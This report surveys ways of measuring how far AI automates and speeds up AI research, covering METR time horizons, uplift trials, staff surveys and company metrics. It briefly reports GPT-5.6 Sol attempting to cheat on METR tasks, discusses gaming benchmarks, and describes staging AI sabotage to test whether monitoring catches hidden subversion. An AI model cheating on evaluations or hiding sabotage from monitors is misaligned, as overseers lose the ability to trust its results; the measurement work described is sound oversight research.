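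Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. For AI, tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder than those that take two minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in horizons less impressive than it looked. Recent growth is less affected, because the leading models passed half an hour long ago and longer tasks do get steadily harder.

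### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

METR is running short of tasks long enough to test the strongest models. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can greatly change a strong model's estimated time horizon. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR had usually expected its estimates to be within about a factor of two.

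*How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, shows how a developer could exploit the small number of tasks. One group of tasks, which each take people a few hours, contained only 14, and many of them came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on such contests, even if the model became no better at AI research.

Technical choices matter more when there are few long tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, while its estimates for older models changed less. In May, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

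Cheating made the problem much worse when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to R&D World, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, which is its usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research, which suggests that evaluators can sometimes judge whether a model has this ability even when the benchmark doesn't produce a usable number.

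Even an accurate horizon would still describe tidy tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier work and when people judge the result as a whole. Judging by the companies' own estimates, this difference appears to matter a lot. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Some staff requests may be impossible or badly explained, which would lower the internal figures. But real research includes messy requests, so a test without them will overstate what AI can do there.

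### Research without a scoring rule

METR's November update also included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, normaltech.ai, August 2026) reports the broadest test of judgement so far. Kirgis and colleagues asked two teams that had written but not yet published AI papers to write down their main research questions. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the same questions and write a paper, and the original researchers reviewed the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Because the original papers weren't public, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training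 or found them online.

The reviewers rejected both papers. Some of the agents' early ideas impressed them, but the agents quickly dropped those ideas after trying them on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. The AI reviewers they used to criticise their drafts found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it.

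Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the failures could come from the software that runs the agent, since better software could track the budget and force the agent to reconsider its direction. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some members of their team are known for doubting that RSI will bring explosive progress. They recruited co-authors with other views to guard against bias. They report that the team still disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first ideas.

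Still, agents in RSI Bench also stopped early and tested the wrong ideas, and that benchmark used newer models and 45 tasks written by other people. This makes it less likely that the failures came only from the choice of two papers or from the reviewers' preferences.

Agents did much better in Anthropic's April experiment, where people had written the scoring rules, so an agent could try an idea, see its score and move on. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide whether a weak first result came from a bad idea or bad data, and they were often wrong.

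How much this slows AI research depends on how much of that research can proceed by raising a score. Kirgis and colleagues expect quick gains in areas such as efficiency, where a computer can check the result, but they don't think such gains will lead to explosive progress. They leave open whether AI needs to do open-ended research for progress to accelerate. Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't require AI to do so, since people still chose the research directions. A longer acceleration might require it if researchers can't find and judge new directions as fast as AI can explore them.

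### How long a benchmark lasts

Benchmarks can saturate quickly. METR released its enlarged set of tasks on 29 January 2026 and published its warning about estimates above 16 hours on 8 May, just over three months later. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, tasks that challenge today's models will be too easy within months, and METR would have to make its longest tasks about ten times as long for the set to last another year.

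Timing people on long tasks is very expensive. Suppose skilled professionals cost $100 an hour and three of them attempt each task. Timing a 16-hour task would cost $4,800, and a 160-hour task $48,000. Thirty of the longer tasks would cost more than $1.4 million, even if everyone succeeded at the first attempt. Each attempt would also take a person about a month full-time, during which the time horizon would grow by another fifth. METR can estimate the times instead, as it did for most of its long tasks, but then the horizon depends partly on METR's guesses.

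Scale avoids this cost by leaving people out of the comparison. RSI Bench can also stay informative for longer than a pass-or-fail test, because an agent that beats the baseline can still do better. But nobody knows how high scores can go. If the highest achievable score within the budget is 45, GPT-6.2 Astra is already two-thirds of the way there. At 4.8 points a month, models would reach 45 in little more than three months, whereas 90 would take about a year. Scale plans to keep adding tasks, which will keep the benchmark difficult but make later scores harder to compare with earlier ones unless Scale also reports results on the original 45 tasks.

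Shadow evaluations should stay useful for longer, since each uses a new paper and human reviewers can recognise work that is better than they expected. But each one requires an unpublished paper and experts who know its subject well enough to judge a rival answer.

### What a benchmark costs

Computing is a fairly small part of the total cost. Testing one model on RSI Bench takes 135 attempts, which use at most 1,620 H100-hours and cost less than $5,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Testing all 13 models would take at most about 21,000 hours, or $63,000. These figures exclude the cost of running the agents' own models and of the trials that Scale carries out before accepting a task.

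People's time probably costs far more. If the 60 or so researchers who helped build RSI Bench each spent only two weeks on it, they did more than two years of expert work in total. Experts spent up to 568 hours attempting RE-Bench's seven problems. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' records for two papers, on top of the reviewers' time.

Running an existing benchmark also takes staff time. METR makes about 1,000 runs for each model, which should take a day but takes one or two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repair and several people have to check suspicious results for cheating. METR has skipped some important models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had ten business days of access and used only five tasks. One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun,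 and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

Building another large set of automatically graded tasks looks like a poor use of experts' time when experts are this scarce. RSI Bench already tests much of what such a set would cover, and its biggest weakness is that nobody can say what a good score is. Having three experts each spend 12 hours on every task at $100 an hour would cost about $160,000. Their scores would show how far the best models are from skilled people and how much models could still improve on the benchmark.

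## Trials, experiments and surveys of how much AI speeds up researchers

Scores from human experts would make RSI Bench easier to interpret, but they would still compare AI working alone with people working alone. Most AI research is now done by people and AI together, and a randomised trial of uplift directly measures the effect of this collaboration. The organisers collect real tasks, randomly choose which ones people may use AI for, and compare how long the tasks take. If developers chose for themselves, one who used AI only for easy tasks would finish those tasks sooner even if the AI did nothing.

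### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 open-source developers. On average they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, with even odds, whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For the other tasks they could use no generative AI.

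Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done. In this trial the developers described each task before the coin toss, so they had to finish the same task either way. The researchers calculated the effect of AI as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, developers took 34% longer with AI before any adjustment. The tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' own forecasts, and correcting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown was probably real but could have been small.

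The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had forecast a saving of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Although the developers were wrong about whether AI would help, they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI was unreliable enough that developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The AI also lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the code, and the developers were too optimistic about its usefulness. Several of these reasons apply much less to someone starting a new project, and the models are now long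 out of date, so the 19% slowdown is of little use for judging today's AI. The gap between measured and perceived speed still matters because surveys rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour for about 490 hours of work, or roughly $74,000. Its staff also watched and labelled 143 hours of screen recordings.

### When people refuse to work without AI

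METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, pointed towards a speed-up. AI cut the returning developers' time by an estimated 18% and the new developers' by 4%, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown of 9%.

METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks. One developer finished none of the tasks that required working without AI. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse.

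Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI but only two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial for fear of having to do it without AI, the trial will show no speedup. One participant described avoiding this kind of task.

Better analysis of the submitted tasks can't remove this bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to help with, and 25% for the developer who gained most, but these figures still leave out the tasks that nobody submitted. The first trial had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting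 to do without AI.

The hours spent on each task also became hard to record, because developers could start an AI agent on one task and work on something else while they waited. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial's method "now unreliable".

METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks. But even more people would then refuse to join, and the trial would need many more participants to detect the same effect because people differ so much in speed.

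Comparing newer AI with older AI looks more promising, because nobody would have to work without AI and the result would bear directly on feedback strength. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes having engineers work through a fixed set of tasks with each new coding agent. Different engineers would do the tasks each time, since anyone who had seen a task before would be faster. Fifty one-hour tasks would cost roughly $10,000 for each new model, or perhaps ten times as much with AI research experts.

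A trial with fifty tasks would detect only large differences, since METR could not rule out a slowdown with more than 800. Outsiders working on unfamiliar code would also probably gain more from AI than a company's own researchers do. Even so, a funder would learn more about feedback from repeating the trial with AI researchers for several models than from another set of automatically graded tasks.

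METR (2026) also made a forecast that took much less effort, in which three of its staff acted out working with agents whose time horizons were 17 times as long as those of February 2026. They estimated that they would get about three times as much done as with the February models. This implies that uplift rises roughly with the horizon to the power of 0.39. If horizons grow tenfold a year, the amount people get done would grow about 2.5-fold a year. The estimate deserves little weight because it comes from three people playing a game, though it does concern the right quantity.

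Records of real work are another substitute for a trial. METR (2026) used an AI model to read 5,305 transcripts of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The seven staff appeared to finish this work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. METR treats these figures as loose upper limits. The AI model's estimates were usually longer than the 34 human estimates METR compared them with, and the transcripts leave out everything staff did without Claude Code. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, a way of working that METR's trials had not captured.

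Publishing how long tasks took gives AI developers almost nothing to optimise. Publishing recordings of experts fixing real software, or the full transcripts, is riskier because a company could probably use them to train coding models. METR can release the times and keep the recordings private without making the result much less informative.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Even a person with perfect recall could give several correct answers when asked how much AI helps. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends four hours a day on documents, which take an hour each, and four on code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour but does not speed up documents. The engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a code change in a day, and now finishes four of each.

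The work the engineer used to do in a day would take 4.8 hours with AI, so the engineer is 1.7 times as fast on the old tasks. The work the engineer now does in a day would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer is three times as fast on the new tasks. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it has risen by a factor of 2.2.

The gain in value will usually lie between the other two figures, provided people choose their tasks sensibly. The figure for new tasks is too high because people take on extra work only because AI has made it quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". For example, a researcher might build an attractive dashboard that would once have taken a week but adds little to the project. In an internal Anthropic survey that METR cites, 27% of the work people did with Claude would not otherwise have happened.

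Trials like METR's are designed to measure the time saved on particular tasks, and the transcript method measures speed on new tasks. For AI research, the gain in value is a more useful measure than either, but researchers usually have to ask people to estimate it.

### What staff surveys can tell

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was threefold, while three differently worded questions about value produced medians between 1.4 and 2 times. A company that asks only how much faster its staff work could therefore easily get a figure 50% higher than the real gain in value, even if their estimates are accurate.

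Respondents may have misjudged the gain by a lot. They estimated in retrospect that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around the time METR's trial found that AI was slowing experienced developers down. The two groups did different work, so both figures could be right. But METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, and METR leans towards thinking this was because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

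The people who answered may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2% of those METR emailed took part, and heavy AI users may have been more willing to complete a long survey about AI. A company surveying its own staff can avoid much of this problem by getting nearly everyone to respond.

The March 2026 poll in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain was about Claude Mythos Preview and, according to METR, took place on Slack. Anthropic took the result seriously, but reported in April that when it investigated early claims of major research contributions by the model, the contributions turned out to be smaller than first claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

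Anthropic's code output offers a rough check on the fourfold figure. In the first quarter of 2026, contributors merged 5.8 times as much code as before. Under Kwa's assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding, this alone would make them about 2.4 times as productive. To reach a fourfold gain, AI would also have to make the rest of their work nearly three times as fast. If the second quarter's figure of eight times better reflects how people were working when they answered the poll, the rest of their work would need to be twice as fast. Both speedups seem unlikely for meetings, planning and interpreting results, so the poll's fourfold figure is probably too high, especially as some of the extra code may be padding.

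A survey can also be biased downwards. To assess Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. In its May 2026 review, METR found several problems:

- The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%.
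- The survey opened by telling staff that their answers would help decide whether to rule out a dangerous level of capability, and a table referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five people initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up only with them. The company had no comparable conversation with anyone whose answer suggested low risk.
- METR doubted that people could judge the limits of a model they had not used for long, given how badly developers had judged AI's effect on their own work.

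One of the five never directly withdrew the higher answer, but Anthropic originally reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR called this a miscounted response and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, and agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this risk judgment mainly on its own tests and on months of public use without reports of the model automating research, because the survey's 16 answers could not have established it.

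Anthropic later surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months' work on its software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, but this time it reported the answers without such a discussion. That is an improvement on the earlier survey, although neither measured uplift.

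METR recommends that surveys ask about value, use neutral wording and let people give any percentage. It also suggests asking managers or staff who study productivity, who may judge the gain more accurately than people assessing themselves. But managers who have chosen to spend heavily on AI would have their own reasons to think it was working.

Surveys inside a company take little staff time. A ten-minute poll of 130 people would take about 22 hours in total. Outside surveys cost more. METR paid roughly 70% of its respondents an average of $200, or about $49,000 in total. Publishing the results probably speeds up AI progress very little, since a rival learns that staff feel more productive but not what they do differently. A high figure could still attract investors or lead a rival to put more money into its own coding agents.

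### If the fourfold gain were real

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what Anthropic's figure would mean if it were true. Under its strict definition of a fourfold gain, Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI or with no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Having four times as many staff would be worth much less, because people cannot divide research perfectly between them. The definition also differs from taking four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI, since some of that work might be tasks that staff would not have bothered to do without it. Anthropic did not publish the question it asked staff, so outsiders cannot tell which of these they had in mind.

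Redwood uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. If the computing power available for experiments stays the same, staff who are four times as fast find better algorithms 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect:

overall speed-up = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

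This is close to the twofold pace that Anthropic treats as a warning. In response, Redwood would shorten its median forecast for AI that can automate coding from four years to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already more capable than Redwood had thought, and the rest from expecting faster progress. A credible measurement of uplift could change forecasts substantially.

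Redwood guessed that AI had multiplied labour by about 1.55, which under the same formula would multiply the pace of overall progress by less than 1.2. By October, METR estimated in its investigation that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. If AI caused all of that increase, the formula implies that it multiplied labour more than fivefold. Newer models explain some of the difference, but Redwood's guess may also have been too low, or its weights may understate what faster staff can achieve.

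Anthropic estimated in published work that doubling overall progress would take about a fortyfold uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Redwood's central estimate is much lower, at 5.3-fold. Even if labour has a weight of only 0.3, the lowest Redwood considers plausible, a 21-fold uplift would be enough. Anthropic may have meant only that its staff would answer "40" in a survey by the time progress doubled. If so, the survey number is hard to use for anything except comparison with earlier surveys, and the company should publish the survey's wording so that others can make that comparison.

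Redwood would rather survey employees who have thought carefully about these definitions than a representative sample. That would reduce confusion, but people who think about AI forecasting may share assumptions. Asking both groups the same questions would take a few more hours and show whether the choice of respondents changes the results.

### What AI researchers wanted to measure

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. Five of them suggested measuring how much more researchers get done with AI tools, instead of testing autonomous agents.

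The participants' preferences largely followed their forecasts. The two who expected the most automation clearly favoured tests of agents, while the two who expected the least most emphatically favoured studying productivity. A test of full automation is of little use to someone who expects AI only to assist people for years to come. One participant thought a 20–50% improvement in productivity was an extremely optimistic upper limit for the following five years.

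Agents have since advanced much faster than that participant expected, so tests of agents are more useful than the interviews might suggest. But uplift is still just as important, because what people produce with AI is closer to what determines the pace of progress than an agent's score alone.

Owen also suggested measuring how AI affects whole research projects on a small scale. A project lasting several weeks would include planning, failed experiments and waiting for chips, which METR's two-hour tasks mostly left out. Repeating such projects often enough to average out luck would be expensive. The interviews were cheap and carried almost no risk of speeding anyone up, but eight opinions are only useful for deciding what to measure.

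### Whether chips limit the gain

Trials and staff surveys estimate labour speed-up. Converting that into overall progress requires knowing how much research depends on computing power. Redwood considers a labour weight from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible. Across that range, a fourfold gain in labour speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

A randomized experiment could narrow the range of estimates for how much research progress depends on computing power. Research teams chosen at random would get four times the computing power of the others, and all teams would have similar staff, use the same AI and try to improve the same kind of model. If the teams with more computing power made about 1.5 times as much progress, computing power would have a weight of about 0.3, and faster AI labour could speed up research a great deal without more chips. If they made 2.6 times as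 much progress, the weight would be about 0.7, and most of the benefit of faster labour would depend on buying more chips.

The weights might change as AI improves, so the experimenters should repeat the comparison with weaker and stronger AI. If extra chips doubled the progress of teams with a weak model but quadrupled that of teams with a strong one, chips would be a tighter limit for the teams with the strong model. Further gains in AI labour would then add less and less unless the supply of chips grew too. If extra chips doubled progress for both groups, the results would show no sign of a tightening limit over the range tested.

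Most of the cost would be people's time. Suppose 20 two-person teams worked for four weeks, half with 100 H100-hours per team and half with 400. The computing would cost $15,000 at $3 an hour, and the researchers would cost about $640,000 at $100 an hour. A leading company could use its own staff and much larger budgets, if it were willing to give some teams fewer chips than they wanted.

The main bias in an affordable version is its small scale. Researchers could measure this by trying improvements found in small training runs in runs ten and then a hundred times as large. If the gains survived, researchers could search for new algorithms using small runs, and a shortage of chips would hold them back less. If most of the gains faded, each promising idea would need an expensive test, however quickly AI could propose new ones. The final test would need a training run as large as those of the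 leading companies, so outsiders could not do it alone.

This last experiment carries a much higher risk of speeding up AI development than a survey or an uplift trial, because it would identify techniques that work in large training runs. Publishing only the share of gains that survived would answer the question about chips without giving competitors the techniques, although the company that ran the experiment could still use them immediately.

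## Company records and outside investigations

AI companies already hold much of the evidence that is hard to get from trials. Their payrolls, computing bills and code histories cover whole projects on real hardware, including the failed experiments and the waiting for chips that short trials leave out. Creating these records doesn't require anyone to work without AI. But each company decides what to count and what to publish, so outsiders have to either trust its figures or send someone in to check them.

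### What a company could count

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track how much research AI does, the pace of progress, and oversight, meaning whether people understand the research process and can control it. Many of the metrics cover more than one of these. The paper also rates how feasible each metric is and how sensitive a company would find the results.

| Metric | What it tracks | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
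|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Automation, pace | High | Low |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Automation, pace | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Automation, pace, oversight | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Automation, pace, oversight | High | Low |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Automation, pace, oversight | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
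| How researchers spend their time | Automation, oversight | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Automation, oversight | Low to moderate | High |
| What AI may do without human approval | Automation, oversight | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How the company divides its computing power | Automation | Moderate to high | High |
| Computing's share of research spending | Automation | High | Moderate |
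| Tests of whether monitoring catches sabotage | Oversight | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | Oversight | High | Low to moderate |
| Faults in AI's work, by level of review | Oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Incidents of AI subverting research | Oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

A company reveals little sensitive information by publishing benchmark scores or staff surveys, and a fair amount of both is already public. The two most sensitive metrics are how a company divides its computing power and how far AI shapes its major decisions. Both describe automation inside the company much more directly than a benchmark score does, so voluntary publication will tend to leave out the better evidence.

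A company could measure how its researchers spend their time by having an AI model classify what is on their screens. The software would separate ordinary research, such as writing code or interpreting results, from prompting AI, reviewing its output and fixing its mistakes. A large shift towards working with AI would be strong evidence of automation. The records could also be used to test assumptions behind current estimates. Kwa's estimate that eight times as much code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive assumes that they used to spend half their time coding. If the true share was 30%, the same formula gives 1.9, and if it was 70%, it gives 4.3. The software would miss ideas that researchers have away from their screens, and staff may object to the loss of privacy.

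Computing's share of research spending, which economists call the capital share, needs only ordinary accounting:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending

Suppose a company spends $2 billion on research staff and $6 billion on computing for research, so its capital share is 75%. The next year it spends the same amount on staff but $18 billion on computing, and the share rises to 90%. The share may have risen because AI agents are doing more of the work, because the company started a larger training run, or because it paid more for its chips.

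Company records can help distinguish between these explanations by showing how computing power is divided between training, experiments, evaluation, serving customers and running AI for the company's own staff. If 20% of the $18 billion is spent on running AI for researchers, that is $3.6 billion, or 18% of all research spending. Cunningham and colleagues could not find this figure in any published source. Under their accounting method, an 18% share means one extra ECI point makes research about 3% to 5% more productive, far below the roughly 15% at which feedback could sustain an acceleration. Two figures from a company's accounts could therefore greatly narrow the range of plausible answers.

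OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing that goes to coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be 2% or 60%. The current share would be much more useful to know than the growth rate.

Headcount is harder to interpret. A falling number of researchers would suggest that AI was replacing them, but a rising number wouldn't show the opposite. Until AI can do everything, it may make the remaining human work more valuable, and a company might then hire more people to do it. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how much performance varies among researchers, since a widening gap could mean that those who use AI well are pulling ahead. Headcount may be most useful for checking whether hiring explains faster progress. If the pace doubles in a year when the research staff triples, the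 added staff may account for much of the gain.

What matters for oversight is the gap between how much the research needs and how much it gets. The most direct way to estimate this gap is to look back at AI's finished work. A company might pick 1,000 AI-written code changes at random each quarter, record how closely people reviewed each one, and wait to see which prove faulty. If the number of faulty changes rises from 10 to 30 while the level of review stays the same, the research needs more oversight than before. A related Anthropic analysis found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That suggests AI can help close the gap, although the analysis covered only bugs that had already caused incidents.

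Incidents in which AI tries to subvert research are harder to count, because a low count could mean either that AI behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. A company can estimate how many incidents it misses by telling an AI system to sabotage experiments and checking how often the company's monitoring detects it. If monitoring detects half of these staged attempts and has also found ten real ones, the true number of real attempts may be about 20, or more if they are better hidden than the staged ones.

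Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag behind events. A single task that only people can do might slow progress at a company that has automated nearly everything else. Once AI learned to do that task, progress could speed up dramatically while most of the metrics barely changed. They also suggest having independent organisations check or collect the data, because companies might understate automation if they feared government intervention.

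### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Companies' records can be compared only if the companies divide research into the same tasks. Epoch AI has proposed a list of more than sixty tasks for this purpose. The closest entry in the American jobs database has tasks as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's list includes tasks as specific as catching problems during a training run. One of its six categories covers running things, with separate parts for monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users. The researchers split a task whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times.

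The 0-to-5 ratings are meant to become a measure that people can follow over time. An average rating would be a poor choice because it can hide tasks that AI barely helps with. Suppose AI at one company does large parts of every task under close direction, a 3 on the scale. At another company, AI does half of the tasks alone, a 5, and barely helps with the rest, a 1. Both companies average 3. If each task used to take the same time and researchers still do all of them, the second company can at most roughly double its speed, because half of its tasks take about as long as before. The first company has no such limit. Anyone using the ratings should therefore publish one for each task, weighted by the hours researchers spend on it.

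Companies could supply those hours from time records, and could sort their staff's AI sessions by task to see where people use AI. Epoch AI also suggests surveying researchers about uplift on each task. None of this would help competitors much, since AI companies already know most of what a list of their jobs would contain.

The list assumes that AI will do research roughly as people do. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise results, which AI systems may not need to do if they have other ways of communicating. AI might also make progress by a method that no current researcher uses, which the list would miss.

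### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's best-known internal figures are that Claude writes more than 80% of merged code and that code per engineer has risen eightfold. Anthropic gives the baseline for that rise as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. The longer period would give a slightly higher baseline, since output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025.

The two figures are plausible together only if Claude's share is well above 80%. At 80%, engineers would still be writing 1.6 times as much code themselves as they did before, which is hard to believe when one employee reports having written none for about five months.

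Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, as METR found in its trial, and it also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would presumably never have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes added a lot of code but saved far less than four years of work. They also probably helped customers more than they helped develop the next model.

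The size of the overstatement may be changing. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, Claude's code was worth more per line in 2026 than the year before, so a line count would understate recent improvement even though it overstated the total.

Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The company reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

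This is a large improvement in one skill, but it doesn't mean that research is 52 times faster. A program that can be made to run 52 times faster contains a lot of waste, and Anthropic's engineers have presumably removed most such waste from the code for their largest models. The test also supplies a fixed goal and an automatic check, as most research-task benchmarks do.

Records of real work show more about judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%, a difference of about 17 moments. The result doesn't show that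 Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly. But the test compares generations of models on decisions from actual research, which public benchmarks rarely do, and Anthropic can easily repeat it with each new model.

Anthropic also used Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff may have changed which problems they gave Claude over that time, and a model may overrate work that resembles its own. An outside investigator could check for overrating by having people judge a random sample of the sessions.

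### METR inside Anthropic

METR's investigators saw much more than Anthropic has published. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October. The investigators interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, the computing used for training, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". That access also covered separate measures for different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model.

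At $100 an hour, that much work would cost roughly $110,000, plus the time of Anthropic's staff, for an investigation that covered a whole company. METR paid its developers a similar sum, $74,000, for the 2025 trial, which measured a few hundred short tasks.

Anthropic still limited what METR could examine. It could refuse individual requests, and midway through the investigation, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities research. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so the investigation can't show whether safety work is keeping up. METR also never tried the unreleased models and, as Brinsa notes, did not ask to. If Anthropic's scores for those models were wrong, METR would probably have had trouble noticing.

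METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR itself raises a more lasting problem: criticising a company's redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

### How fast the capability index rose

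The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark often saturates too soon to show a change of pace over several years. A capability index avoids this by putting models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

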